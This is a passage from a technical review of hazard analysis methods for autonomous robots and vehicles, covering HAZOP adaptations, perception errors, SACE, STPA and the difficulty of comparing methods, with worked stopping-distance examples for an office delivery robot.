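The comparison has other weaknesses. Osborne and colleagues ran both analyses and had developed one of the methods. Anyone who has already written 32 requirements for a robot is likely to recognise them in a second analysis, and may be slower to see a new one. Osborne and colleagues describe the full HAZOP as very time-consuming but don't report hours for either method. Their result covers only requirements on the robots, which leaves open whether the full HAZOP suggested anything more for the building. They also applied the full HAZOP to activity diagrams, which are not among the three kinds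 of diagram in Guiochet's tables, so they didn't use quite the method he published.

The result comes from one robot system in one controllable building and is not claimed to generalise. A stronger test would have two separate teams analyse the same system, each using one of the methods, and compare their lists with hazards that a third team had found independently.

Guiochet's experience seems to contradict Osborne and colleagues' complaint that HAZOP-UML produces too many combinations, but the two groups' totals are closer than their descriptions suggest. The York table has 834 lines, which is fewer than the deviations Guiochet's analysts considered for any of their robots, but more than the deviations they could interpret for any of them. The two groups seem to disagree mainly about how much work is too much. Neither total is large by the standards of the car industry. Hawkins cites a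 HAZOP of an automated lane-centring system in which applying seven guidewords to 24 functions produced 113 hazardous malfunctions. Analysts also applied STPA, which traces causes through a diagram of the control system, and identified over 1,000 causal factors.

### Perception errors as causes

Many causes of hazardous decisions are errors in the world model. In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid adapted HAZOP to look for these errors. They assume that other engineers have already found the vehicle-level hazards, so their method only has to find perception errors that could lead to those hazards.

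They call such an error a hazardous internal system state, which arises when the system's model of the world, or of its own condition, differs significantly from reality. Only significant differences count, because every world model is slightly wrong. Sensor data takes time to arrive and process, and sensors have limited resolution. An error of five centimetres in a pedestrian's position, for example, is usually not dangerous.

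Molloy and McDermid reinterpreted the standard HAZOP guidewords for camera images and added "intermittent". They illustrate several of them with real errors.

| Guideword | Perception error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | Misses something relevant | Pedestrians at a crossing, partly hidden by trees or by each other |
| More | Detects more things than are relevant | Joins in the concrete detected as taxiway centre lines |
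| As well as | Detects something that isn't there | A cloud formation taken for a crossing truck |
| Other than | Classifies something wrongly | The moon taken for an amber traffic light |
| Late | Identifies something too late for safe behaviour | The woman in Tempe |
| Intermittent | Detects something on and off, or keeps changing its class | The woman in Tempe |

(They write that Uber's software identified the woman as a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact, but in the NTSB's log it classified her as a bicycle.)

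The analyst can't judge from the error alone whether it is dangerous. Molloy and McDermid consider the imaginary truck unlikely to cause harm because it would disappear as the car moved on. Mistaking the moon for a traffic light is more serious, since the car might slow down and be hit by another driver. Their table therefore has columns for the situation and the consequences as well as the deviation and its causes.

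The analyst also needs to know how the rest of the software handles a classification error. In Tempe, the changing classifications might have been far less dangerous if the software had kept the woman's tracking history. An analyst who examined only the classifier could easily have rated the error as minor and missed that remedy.

An analyst cannot write a safety requirement from "the network made a mistake", so the causes column needs more specific entries for a learned classifier. Molloy and McDermid draw on a distinction between three sources of uncertainty that can help supply them. The first is how well the model fits even in good conditions, which developers might improve with a different network or different training data. The second is poor input, such as a dark or blurred image, which might call for better cameras or a second kind of sensor. The third is use outside the model's intended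 scope, for which the natural remedy is to stop the machine from operating there.

The SACE guidance has a similar list of guidewords for perception and suggests adding "erroneous but credible". This is valuable because engineers often protect a system with plausibility checks, and wrong but believable information gets past them. The Cruise car's finding of a side collision in San Francisco is a good example, since there had been a collision and only its details were wrong.

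The examples show that the guidewords can describe known errors, but Molloy and McDermid don't test whether an analyst using them would have predicted that the moon could be mistaken for a traffic light. They also note that several of the guidewords overlap and that experience with the method may allow them to shorten the list.

### Turning causes into requirements

After finding a cause, the analyst decides which part of the system should deal with it. Osborne and colleagues list six requirements for the blind corner. The second column shows where each would take effect, though for some this is a matter of interpretation.

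| Requirement | Where it takes effect | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Take blind corners into account when planning routes | Deciding | Choosing a risky route despite knowing about the corner |
| 2. Slow to 0.25 m/s when approaching a blind corner | Deciding | Arriving too fast to stop |
| 3. Give audible and visible alerts near blind corners | Deciding and acting | Surprising people who can't see the robot |
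| 4. The building management system enforces lower speeds near blind corners | Infrastructure | The robot missing a permanent corner |
| 5. Be aware of blind corners on the planned path | Sensing and understanding | The robot missing any corner, including temporary ones |
| 6. Don't falsely detect blind corners | Sensing and understanding | Stopping suddenly for no reason |

The fourth requirement works even if the robot's world model is wrong, because the building slows the robot down near the corner whether or not the robot has detected the corner. But the requirement covers only corners marked on the building's plans, so it can't help with a bag that someone put down five minutes ago. It also depends on a working connection and on somebody knowing where the robot is.

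The fifth requirement covers the bag, and Osborne and colleagues explain how the robot might meet it. A depth camera measures how far the robot can see in a given direction, and the software compares this with the distance normally expected at that spot. If the measured distance is unusually short, something is probably blocking the view. The requirement therefore splits into one for the sensor, which has to measure distance well enough, and one for the software, which needs a map and a rule for comparing the two distances.

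The sixth requirement is harder to accept as written, because no detector is free of false alarms and engineers could never show that the robot meets it. It also conflicts with the fifth, because making the robot more sensitive to blocked views will usually produce more false alarms. A testable version would set a maximum rate for each error, such as the share of real corners missed and the number of false alarms per kilometre. The engineers would then have to balance the two errors, which is the same problem as choosing a probability threshold for braking.

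### How slow is slow enough

The second requirement sets a numerical limit for an option previously described only as "reduced speed". The robot has to be able to stop within the distance it can see. Osborne and colleagues acknowledge that such limits are hard to set, because the distance at which a robot must detect an object depends on its size, speed and brakes, and they leave the problem for later work.

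Let *v* be the robot's speed, *t* the time it takes to react, *a* its braking rate and *d* the distance to an object when the robot first detects it. The robot covers *vt* before it begins to brake and v²/(2a) while braking, so it stops in time if

vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d.

Suppose t = 0.5 s and a = 0.5 m/s². These values are illustrative and don't come from the York robots. At the required 0.25 m/s, the robot needs

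0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25²/(2 × 0.5) = 0.125 + 0.0625 ≈ 0.19 m.

At 1 m/s, it needs 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 m. If the robot can see only half a metre past the corner, it would be safe at the lower speed and would hit the object at the higher one. Engineers can also start from the distance and solve for the highest safe speed:

v = −at + √(a²t² + 2ad).

With d = 0.5 m, this gives 0.5 m/s, so 0.25 m/s would leave some margin.

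The calculation turns one requirement into three. The robot must detect objects at a distance of at least *d*, the software must react within *t*, and the brakes must achieve the braking rate *a* on every floor in the domain model. If a wet floor halves the braking rate to 0.25 m/s², the stopping distance rises to 0.25 m at the lower speed and 2.5 m at the higher one.

The condition assumes that the object is stationary. The robot takes t + v/a to stop, or one second at 0.25 m/s. A person walking towards it at 1.4 m/s covers 1.4 metres in that time, so the robot would have to detect them about 1.6 metres away to have stopped by the time they meet. At many blind corners this is impossible at any useful speed. Approaching slowly still makes a collision much gentler, but the robot also needs the alerts in the third requirement to give the person a chance to stop.

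Hawkins and colleagues give a similar example for cars. An autonomous car has to stay far enough behind the vehicle in front to react if that vehicle suddenly brakes. Engineers can calculate the distance for each speed, but only by assuming how hard both vehicles can brake and how much grip the road has. SACE requires them to validate these assumptions and record them in the safety case. Otherwise, someone could later fit weaker brakes or extend the service to icy roads without noticing that the distance was no longer safe.

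### The safe operating concept

In SACE, engineers collect the requirements in a safe operating concept, which specifies how the system must behave to be sufficiently safe in its intended surroundings. It defines "sufficiently safe", lists safety requirements for the system as a whole and, where necessary, sets out one or more reduced operating domains.

The definition is difficult, and Hawkins and colleagues largely leave it to other work. They cite a UK Law Commission consultation on how safe an autonomous car should be. The options were as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who doesn't cause accidents, and safer than the average driver. None won a majority.

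The requirements describe behaviour observable from outside the machine. "The car shall keep a sufficient distance from the vehicle in front" belongs in the safe operating concept, but a requirement on the brakes does not, because the engineers may not have designed the brakes yet. As the design becomes more detailed, the engineers pass each requirement down to subsystems such as sensing and control, and then to their components. At every level, they must show that the more detailed requirements preserve the intent of the original.

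SACE therefore deals with causes later than DSA does. In DSA, Osborne and colleagues look for causes first and write requirements for whichever part needs them, so their list for the blind corner includes both visible behaviour, such as slowing down, and internal matters, such as being aware of the corner. In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues first require safe behaviour whatever the cause, then use HAZOP and FMEA to search each level of the design for failures that could prevent it.

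For example, an analysis might show that an office robot's object detector can miss translucent walls. The engineers might respond by adding a different type of sensor, because a second sensor of the same type would probably miss the same walls.

With SACE's order, the main requirements still apply if the sensors change. DSA's order leads to a practical remedy sooner, which may suit a small team that already has a robot. In either case, engineers have to revisit earlier steps, because a new component can introduce a new cause.

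A reduced operating domain is a smaller set of conditions that applies when the machine can no longer operate safely across its full domain, often because something has failed. If a passenger shuttle loses its long-range sensors, it may continue at a low maximum speed to a place where people can get off. Engineers can also restrict what the machine does. A car that enters emergency roadworks could drive itself more slowly, hand everything except lane-keeping to the driver, or both.

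These restrictions are also decisions, and they can be hazardous. In another example from Hawkins and colleagues, an insulin pump that loses contact with the patient's electronic records may not change the infusion rate until the connection returns or a clinician steps in. This prevents changes based on incomplete information, but it also keeps the pump at its current rate, which is dangerous when the patient's blood sugar is rising. An analyst should therefore run each reduced domain through the decision table again, with the failure included in the scenario.

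### A trial on a nuclear glovebox

The fullest account of engineers outside York using the decision analysis in SACE is *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics* (Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues, 2024), which describes a safety case for a robotic glovebox at the UK Atomic Energy Authority. A glovebox is a sealed container in which operators handle hazardous material, normally through gloves built into its walls. Skilled operators are scarce, so the team wanted a robot that could identify, cut, clean and package radioactive samples.

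The hardware was a real modified glovebox with two robot arms, but the AI that would make the decisions was hypothetical. The engineers could therefore work from an actual parts list and discuss the case with the nuclear regulator without putting anyone at risk. With no actual AI to test, though, nobody could check whether a machine built to the requirements would behave safely.

The number of possible tasks soon became too large, so the team selected four use cases: moving the arm to a destination, grasping an object, preparing to cut a sample, and classifying objects. The first two resemble many other tasks in the glovebox, and the team expected the other two to be hazardous. Even then, the decision analysis produced many outcomes, so the engineers rated their severity to separate those that could harm people from those that were merely inconvenient.

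Two of the hazardous scenarios show how the analysis led to requirements. In one, the arm is carrying an object and continues on its path even though its own mounting frame is in the way. The impact could damage the frame and break the glovebox's containment. The arm must therefore keep a safe separation from the frame while travelling. In the other, the arm grasps a radioactive object with the wrong gripping tool attached, which could damage the object or spread contamination. The arm must therefore ensure that it has the correct tool before it grasps anything.

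Both requirements prevent the dangerous situation rather than limit the damage afterwards, which fits the nuclear industry's preference for prevention. They are still far from specific enough for an engineer to build from. "Safe separation" needs a distance, which depends on the arm's speed and braking, as with the delivery robot. The team expected this requirement to lead to further requirements for the machine vision system.

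The sealed box made the analysis easier than it would be in a street or an office, because the engineers could control the pressure, humidity and lighting, but they still couldn't be sure they had considered every relevant condition. Mulvana and colleagues report that SACE has no guidance on how to validate this, so they relied on peer review. They also struggled with the early stages, in which a small change to the domain model, the operating scenarios or the machine's capabilities could force them to revise the other two.

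Timing was also a problem. Mulvana and colleagues conclude that engineers can't apply SACE after choosing the hardware, because the analysis is supposed to shape the design. Yet their own hardware was largely fixed from the start, and they expect few autonomous systems, especially in the nuclear industry, to be designed from scratch. Many teams will probably also have to work with hardware that is already largely fixed, and accept that some of the best remedies are no longer available.

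They estimate that a first safety case of this kind roughly doubles the time spent on safety assurance. They had completed about 40 per cent of the project when they wrote, so this is an early estimate. Two of the six co-authors, Hawkins and Osborne, also helped write SACE, so the paper is not fully independent, although they are frank about the difficulties.

In a significant number of cases, the engineers realised that they could replace an autonomous decision with a fixed, predefined behaviour. The team wasn't looking for this finding, but it may be the most useful one. Removing a decision also removes its rows from the table and the need to work out what the machine might believe when making it. This is easier in a sealed box than on a road, where situations that a fixed rule's designers didn't foresee will eventually arise. Cruise's rule for pulling over after a side collision was also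 a predefined behaviour.

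## System-Theoretic Process Analysis and unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method in which engineers look for commands that would be unsafe in the situation where a controller gives them. Leveson developed the method, which is based on the view that accidents come from inadequate control. A machine carries out most of its decisions by issuing commands, so STPA overlaps with much of Decision Safety Analysis (DSA). Engineers can also apply STPA to the people and organisations around the machine. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to carry out the analysis.

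### Accidents as inadequate control

The Mars Polar Lander is one of the handbook's examples. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs signalled that the lander had touched the ground. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. This was normal for the sensors, but nobody had put it in the software requirements. Although no part had failed, the software shut down the engines while the lander was still 40 metres above the surface.

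In FMEA and fault tree analysis, engineers break a system into parts or events, study them separately and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas accept that this works if each part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole and no feedback loops link the parts indirectly. They think these conditions held well enough for older electromechanical systems but often don't hold for systems that depend heavily on software.

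System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as keeping the system within constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Whatever helps to enforce a constraint counts as control, including backup parts, maintenance procedures, regulation and insurance. A hazard can therefore arise without any failure, when the control was never adequate. Engineers following ISO 26262 mostly look for the effects of faults, so Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues (2017), in *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture*, proposed that developers of fully automated vehicles use STPA to support that work.

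This definition of control is so broad that anyone can attribute any accident to inadequate control after it has happened, just as a sceptic can attribute any bad decision to a specification fault. The idea is useful only if the steps built on it lead an analyst to the problem before an accident happens.

### Losses, hazards and the control structure

The York delivery robot can illustrate the four steps of STPA. Osborne and colleagues did not apply STPA to it, so the entries below are examples, not their findings.

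In step one, the analyst names the losses to prevent, such as injury to a person, and then the hazards. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. The robot's hazards include failing to keep a safe distance from people and objects, and blocking an escape route. The analyst would also list the robot moving too fast to stop on a wet floor, but not the wet floor itself, because the robot's designers don't control the floor. Burton and colleagues use a broader sense of hazard that includes the wet floor. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards. The analyst then reverses each hazard to get a safety constraint, such as "the robot must keep a safe distance from people and objects".

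In step two, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of what controls what. A controller is a person or machine that makes decisions to achieve a goal. Its commands are control actions, and the thing it commands is the controlled process. Feedback is the information the controller receives about that process. The controller also has a process model, its internal picture of the process and the surroundings, and a control algorithm, the rule for choosing commands from that picture. In a person, the process model is a mental model, and the control algorithm is a set of procedures or habits.

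The robot's motors and brakes go at the bottom of the diagram. The navigation software sits above them, sets speed and direction, and receives readings from the wheels and the depth camera. Robot HQ assigns it jobs, and the building management system can lower the robot's speed near permanent corners. The building's managers go at the top because they decide where robots may travel and who tells the robot team when the layout changes.

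Drawing the diagram can already reveal a problem, such as a controller that lacks the feedback it needs. The building management system, for instance, can't lower the robot's speed at the right moment unless it receives the robot's position. An arrow means only that a command can travel that way. Leveson and Thomas warn analysts not to assume that the command will arrive or be followed.

### Four ways a command can be unsafe

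Step three is to look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context and worst-case environment. Leaving out a necessary command also counts. The analyst considers four ways this can happen, and the table applies them to the command to slow down.

| How the command is unsafe | Example for the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Not given | The software doesn't command the robot to slow down as it approaches a blind corner |
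| Given | The software commands sudden slowing in an open corridor while someone walks close behind |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | The software commands slowing only half a metre before a blind corner |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The software ends the slow-down before the robot can see round the corner |

The late command is easy to check with the illustrative braking rate used earlier for this robot, 0.5 m/s². To slow from 1 m/s to the required 0.25 m/s, the robot needs

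(1² − 0.25²) / (2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.94 m.

If the command takes effect only half a metre before the corner, the robot reaches the corner at √(1² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.7 m/s, nearly three times the required speed. An analyst who recorded only that the robot chose to slow down would mark this case as correct.

A command of the right type can also be unsafe because its size is wrong. Suppose the software slows the robot to 0.6 m/s where it can see only half a metre ahead. With a reaction time of half a second, the robot travels 0.3 metres before braking and 0.36 metres while braking, so it needs 0.66 metres to stop. Leveson and Thomas treat such errors as a subcategory of "given" and tell analysts to check whether a command is too large, too small or in the wrong direction.

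The duration category applies only to commands that stay in force, such as a temporary speed limit. If the designers use separate commands for "slow down" and "resume speed", the last entry in the table becomes a "resume speed" command given too early. A slow-down that lasts too long can also be unsafe, because a robot that creeps along a corridor during an evacuation may block an escape route.

Every unsafe control action needs a context that describes the real state of the world, such as "as the robot approaches a blind corner". Writing "when the software wrongly records an open corridor" is a mistake because it describes a possible cause, which belongs in the next step. Hawkins and colleagues leave the belief state out of their hazardous scenarios for the same reason.

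STPA is a worst-case method, so the analyst also ignores existing safeguards. The missing slow-down command stays on the list even if the building management system would probably slow the robot anyway. This keeps engineers from dismissing a problem too early, but they cannot easily tell from the list alone what to fix first.

Leveson and Thomas describe the four categories as provably complete, which is plausible because a command is either present or absent and everything else concerns its size or timing. But the categories do not ensure that an analyst considers every context. An analyst who never thinks of a glass door will go through all four categories without writing "as the robot approaches a glass door". Harper and Caleb-Solly expect a similar limit for their ontology.

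### Why the robot would not slow down

Each unsafe control action can be turned into a constraint on the controller. For the late command, the constraint would be that slowing must begin at least 0.94 metres before a blind corner. In step four, the analyst writes loss scenarios to find out how the software could break that constraint. These scenarios explain why a controller would give an unsafe command or why a safe command would have no effect.

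Leveson and Thomas list four reasons a controller may issue an unsafe command: it physically fails, its control algorithm is flawed, another controller gives it an unsafe command, or its process model is wrong. They illustrate the last with an automatic brake controller on an aircraft. During a skid, the system repeatedly releases and reapplies the brakes, and the measured wheel speed may briefly reach zero. Although that reading is accurate, the controller could wrongly treat the aircraft as stationary and stop braking while it is still rolling down the runway.

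One unsafe control action for the delivery robot occurs when its software gives no slow-down command at a blind corner. The software might recognise temporary blind corners by a camera view that is unusually short compared with recent trips past the same spot.

Someone stacks boxes beside a desk. On the first day, the camera's view is unusually short, so the robot slows down. The boxes stay for two weeks because nobody is responsible for clearing them, and the building's managers have no routine for reporting such changes to the robot team. As the short view gradually becomes normal, the software stops recording a blind corner, and the robot passes the boxes at 1 m/s. It needs 1.5 metres to stop from that speed but can see only half a metre, so it hits a person who steps out from behind the boxes.

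The camera measured correctly and the software made the comparison its designers intended. The scenario suggests it would be better for the robot to slow down whenever it can't stop within the distance it can see, even if that distance is normal. Having somebody check the corridors would also help, but it would be a weaker remedy because people have to remember to do it.

Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake at this step is to list single causes, such as "sensor error" or "boxes in corridor", without a scenario that connects them. The analysis then narrows to something like FMEA. In the example, the boxes, the updating rule and the missing routine would each look fairly harmless alone.

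Other scenarios begin with a correct command. The software might command the robot to slow down in time, but the wheels slide on a wet floor. The decision and the belief about the corner were both right, so engineers would have to look at the brakes, the tyres or the floor.

### Process models and the decision table

The process model in STPA corresponds to the belief state in the York tables, and the context of an unsafe control action corresponds to the real state. An unsafe control action therefore contains nearly the same information as a York hazardous scenario. For example, "The robot is travelling to its destination, there is a blind corner ahead, and it continues at current speed" means that the software doesn't give the slow-down command.

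A process model can hold much more than the true-or-false entry in a York table, such as the effect of an earlier command, the capabilities of a sensor or a prediction of what another road user will do. Leveson and Thomas point out that a controller may wrongly assume its last command worked, especially if it gets no feedback. A braking controller might then do nothing because its process model shows the vehicle already slowing down.

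STPA also covers timing and duration directly. For the insulin pump, the analyst would separately consider the pump maintaining a rate for too long, whereas the York table has a single row for maintaining the rate. This only partly solves the problem of long sequences of decisions, but it makes the analyst consider the most obvious such sequence.

The control structure also includes organisations. In the scenario with the boxes, the building's managers were part of the cause, but they don't appear in the robot's decision table. In *System Safety for Health Information Technology*, an MIT technical report, Thomas, Leveson and two colleagues apply STPA to health software connected with the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They point out that such software needs effective oversight and management to work safely.

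The decision table has a different advantage. An analyst who fills it in must consider every combination of option, real state and belief, including those that turn out well. For example, the table has a row for the case where the robot misses an object but happens to take another route. An STPA analyst has no reason to record this case, because the robot's choice of route is not an unsafe control action in that context. The missed detection should still appear as a cause of some other unsafe control action, but only if the analyst thinks of it.

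The table also has a column for each belief before anyone knows whether that belief matters. In STPA, the analyst starts from an unsafe command and works backwards to the beliefs that could cause it. This saves a lot of work when a decision depends on many features, because the full table would have millions of rows. It probably also makes it easier for the analyst to stop after finding one convincing explanation.

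### Why the York researchers built their own method

Osborne and colleagues name STPA among the existing techniques they considered adapting. They explain their choice by criticising HAZOP, particularly HAZOP-UML, which they say doesn't support their diagrams of decisions, doesn't explicitly consider the operating domain, and produces too many combinations. They give no separate reasons for passing over STPA, which leaves open how far these objections would apply to it.

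The objection about diagrams partly applies to STPA. A control structure has no decision points and doesn't represent the order in which a robot meets a moving object, a forbidden zone and a blind corner. An STPA user could reply that the order matters less than the list of commands. The category "not given" also makes the analyst consider a robot that does nothing, which may not appear in a sequence diagram.

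The objection about the operating domain is stronger. STPA analysts must give a context for every unsafe command, so they can't ignore the environment, but the four steps don't include a survey of it. An STPA user's best answer would be to use the domain model as that survey and try each of its entries, such as wet floors and glass doors, as a context for each command. STPA allows this, and the result would look a lot like a decision table without the belief column.

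An STPA user can keep the list of unsafe commands short by starting with a few broad commands, but the loss scenarios are harder to limit. The lane-centring analysis that Hawkins cites had more causal factors than there were lines in the full HAZOP-UML that Osborne and colleagues found so time-consuming.

### Two controllers with separate process models

People and machines often share a decision, and STPA handles this by treating each as a controller with its own process model. When Osborne and colleagues published DSA, they planned to apply it to people and robots working together on a task but had not yet done so.

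For example, a driverless car may ask a remote assistant about a stopped school bus. The car's software has a process model based on its cameras and other sensors, while the assistant has a mental model based on the images and questions the car sends. Either model can be wrong while the other is right, and neither the software nor the assistant can directly inspect the other's model.

The assistant controls the car if the design requires the car to follow the assistant's answer, which makes the answer a control action. The answer is information if the software weighs it against its own sensor data. Leveson and Thomas consider mislabeling fairly harmless, because an analyst who labels a command as feedback should find the same scenarios when looking for missing or late feedback.

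One unsafe control action for the assistant is to clear the car to go while the bus's signals are on. The assistant's wrong "No" in Austin was probably an example. An analyst would then look for causes. The image may not have included the stop arm, or the question may have been ambiguous. The assistant may also have expected the car to check the signals itself before moving, while the car's designers expected the assistant to have checked them.

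That last possibility is easy to miss when separate teams design each half of the system. Leveson and Thomas warn that two controllers of the same process can each make assumptions about what the other will do, leaving responsibility unclear. Uber's one-second wait in Tempe had the same weakness because it relied on the operator to be watching the road.

Timing also matters. Suppose the video reaches the assistant one second late, the assistant takes three seconds to answer, and the answer takes another second to return. The car then acts on a description of the road that is five seconds old. If the bus driver switched on the red lights in that time, the answer is now wrong, even though it matched the video. A sensible constraint would require the car to discard any answer that is too old or that arrives after the car's own sensors have registered a change.

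A York table could also include the assistant. If the car can stay, go or ask for help, and the signals are either on or off, there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 rows. Adding a column for the assistant's belief doubles this to 24. The larger table would include the cases in which the car and the assistant disagree, but it would still omit the five-second delay.

### Following information between people and machines

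*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood et al., December 2025) presents another way of analysing shared decisions, which is not a form of STPA. It describes the person and the machine as two loops that each observe, orient, decide and act, much like the York model of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. The loops may run at very different speeds. The analyst draws both in an activity diagram, marks every point where information passes between them, and asks how each exchange could go wrong.

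The questions come in sets that Larwood and colleagues call lenses. One lens covers whether people use the machine's output as the designers intended, trust it too much, use it for something else or ignore it. Another covers the output itself, including its accuracy, whether its errors follow a pattern, whether a small change in the input changes it a lot, and whether it comes with a level of confidence. The analyst adapts these general problems to the application and then traces the causes and effects of each one.

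One example is an imaginary program that recommends landing sequences to an air traffic controller. When an aircraft needs an unplanned landing, the program proposes a new sequence that the controller can't understand in time. Working backwards, the analyst finds that the data may be close to the limits of what the program can handle, or that small changes in the data may keep changing the sequence. Working forwards, the analyst finds that after several such episodes the controller may start to ignore the program, or may accept its recommendations without understanding them.

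The questions about use would be a useful addition to an STPA analysis of remote assistance. An STPA analyst would ask what happens if the remote assistant gives a wrong answer today. With these questions, the analyst would also ask how a year of easy questions affects the assistant's attention. But Larwood and colleagues present only an illustrative example and haven't tested whether analysts who use the lenses find more problems than those who don't. They describe the questions as a starting point, not a complete set.

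### Machines that change their own behaviour

Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, adapted STPA to machines that change their own settings or structure while in service. They divide the machine into a managed system, which does the work, and a managing system, which monitors and reconfigures the managed system. The managing system becomes another controller in the control structure, and each reconfiguration is a control action that can be unsafe.

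They add a step in which the analyst classifies every kind of change the machine can make to itself. The right-hand column below applies their four types to the delivery robot.

| Type | What the managing system may do | Example for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Make changes that don't affect safety functions | Report its position to the log more often |
| I | Choose from settings that engineers have shown to be safe in all conditions | Switch between two speed limits, both low enough for any corridor |
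| II | Choose from preset settings that are safe only under certain conditions | Use a higher speed limit when the building is empty |
| III | Use settings that engineers could not define or show to be safe beforehand | Work out a new speed limit for each corridor |

The type determines what the analyst has to look for. With type I, the main danger is that a defect leads the managing system to apply a setting outside the approved list. With type II, the process model becomes critical, because the managing system might have the building recorded as empty when visitors have just arrived. With type III, the machine has to assess each new setting while it is running, so the analyst also considers what happens if it is slow to fall back to a safe state. Even with type 0, the robot may respond late to an obstacle if it spends too much processor time on its log.

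Diemert and Weber tried the method on three systems from the research literature. For a simple water heater, they found 8 unsafe control actions and 12 loss scenarios. In one of the unsafe actions, the software is slow to register a change in the incoming water and may choose the wrong settings, which could let the water overheat. They found 29 unsafe control actions and 33 loss scenarios for a wireless sensor network that reports incidents to security staff, and 45 and 60 for an underwater vehicle. In one of the vehicle's loss scenarios, a sensor slows down and the vehicle picks a speed too high for that sensor, because the vehicle's model of how speed affects accuracy is wrong.

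Diemert and Weber mainly set out to test whether analysts can use the method, and the examples suggest they can. The number of possible scenarios grows so quickly that they wrote down only one or two for each unsafe action, so the totals don't measure how many problems exist. They accept that the analysis depends on the control structure, which different analysts may draw differently. They believe their template makes the results more consistent, but they didn't have separate analysts try it.

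### Comparisons with other methods

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the causal scenarios that the older methods found, plus many more, and took much less time and money. Some of these comparisons come from presentations at workshops devoted to STPA and its underlying theory. People whose comparisons went badly for STPA may have been less likely to present them there.

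In a more formal test, *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016) had 21 bachelor's and master's students apply STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis to three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and traffic collision avoidance. STPA led to a wider range of software safety requirements than the other two methods. But it took longer for analysts with little or no experience, which contradicts the handbook's claim about cost, at least for beginners. Students are a reasonable choice for testing how easy a method is to learn, but less suitable for testing what experienced engineers would find. The experiment also concerned software requirements, not every kind of hazard.

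For *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Queensland, held three one-day workshops in 2021 on driverless haul trucks, automated underground coal cutting and a remotely operated coal-processing plant. Eight or nine people from industry attended each workshop. They spent about 75 minutes on each of four methods, always in the same order: a preliminary hazard analysis, a version of FMEA that also rates how critical each failure is, a method called SAfER that examines how people choose what to do, and STPA. The table gives the participants' average ratings out of five.

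| Method | Overall effectiveness | Ease of learning |
|---|---|---|
| SAfER | 3.96 | 3.50 |
| STPA | 3.83 | 3.25 |
| Preliminary hazard analysis | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMEA with criticality ratings | 3.70 | 3.63 |

These differences are too small to rank the methods. The researchers have no post-workshop surveys for the haul trucks, and only two to five people answered each question in the other two workshops. About eight people rated SAfER and STPA on three aspects of effectiveness, so changing three answers by one point would produce roughly the 0.13 gap between them. STPA also came last each day, when people were probably tired, although by then they knew the case well.

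The ratings measure opinions, not the number of hazards that each method revealed. The comments are more informative. Participants liked drawing the control diagram, and one said it helped the team reach a common understanding of the system. Hassall and colleagues conclude that no single method was enough and suggest combining parts of several, starting with a diagram like the one in STPA. They also reviewed published comparisons and found mixed results, with older methods better for some applications and newer ones for others. This is hard to reconcile with the handbook's claim that STPA did better in every comparison.

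A 75-minute session is arguably too short to test STPA. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, expects a session of under five and a half hours to produce a superficial analysis, and contrasts it with about 40 hours of hands-on training. The same objection applies to SAfER, which was also new to most participants. But a week of training is a burden for a small team, and a fair comparison would take that into account.

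### When nobody knows how many hazards there are

Even a large experiment with expert analysts would leave a basic problem. Nobody has a complete list of a real system's hazards, so nobody can calculate what share of them a method found. A comparison can only limit that share from above. Let *A* be the set of hazards that one method reveals and *B* the set that another reveals, and assume that all of them are genuine. The true total is at least the size of the two sets combined, so

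share found by the first method ≤ |A| / |A ∪ B|.

Suppose analysts find 40 hazards with STPA and 25 with FMEA, including 15 found with both. The total is 40 + 25 − 15 = 50 distinct hazards, so STPA revealed at most 80 per cent of all the hazards and FMEA at most 50 per cent. If the system actually has 200 hazards, the shares are only 20 and 12.5 per cent.

If STPA finds everything that FMEA does and more, as Leveson and Thomas report, the combined list is the same as the STPA list and the upper limit is 100 per cent. The comparison then shows that STPA is the better of the two, but not how much it missed. York's comparison of DSA with a full HAZOP-UML has the same limitation.

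Counting entries also rewards long lists. One analyst may write "robot fails to slow down" as a single entry, while another may split it into ten, one for each kind of corner. Someone has to remove the duplicates and decide which entries describe credible dangers, ideally without knowing which method produced them.

Testing the methods on a known hazard avoids much of this. Leveson and Thomas mention cases in which analysts did not know that the system they were studying had already had an accident, and only STPA revealed the cause. These results are more persuasive than a count because the accident provides an independent answer to check the analysis against, though each accident tests the methods on only one chain of events. Diemert and Weber describe a broader version, in which researchers compare an analysis with the hazardous events reported over a system's whole lifetime, but they consider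 such studies difficult. Robotaxi companies may be in the best position to attempt one, provided they have kept their analyses from before deployment and will let outsiders compare them with the incident logs.

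## Checking the list and searching for missing scenarios in simulation

Engineers cannot prove that a list of hazardous scenarios is complete, however long it is, and a reader of the list sees only the scenarios that are on it. They can look for omissions by asking somebody else to review the analysis, or by running a simulated version of the machine through many situations to see whether it causes harm in a way that nobody listed.

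### The check in SACE

In Activity 8 of SACE, Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to validate the hazardous scenarios by checking that the list contains every hazardous scenario, that the analysis considered all the relevant agents, domain elements, decision points and outcomes, and that each scenario is specific enough to lead to a safety requirement. A reviewer can test whether a scenario is specific enough by trying to write the requirement. Activity 8 doesn't specify how much checking is enough for the other two checks.

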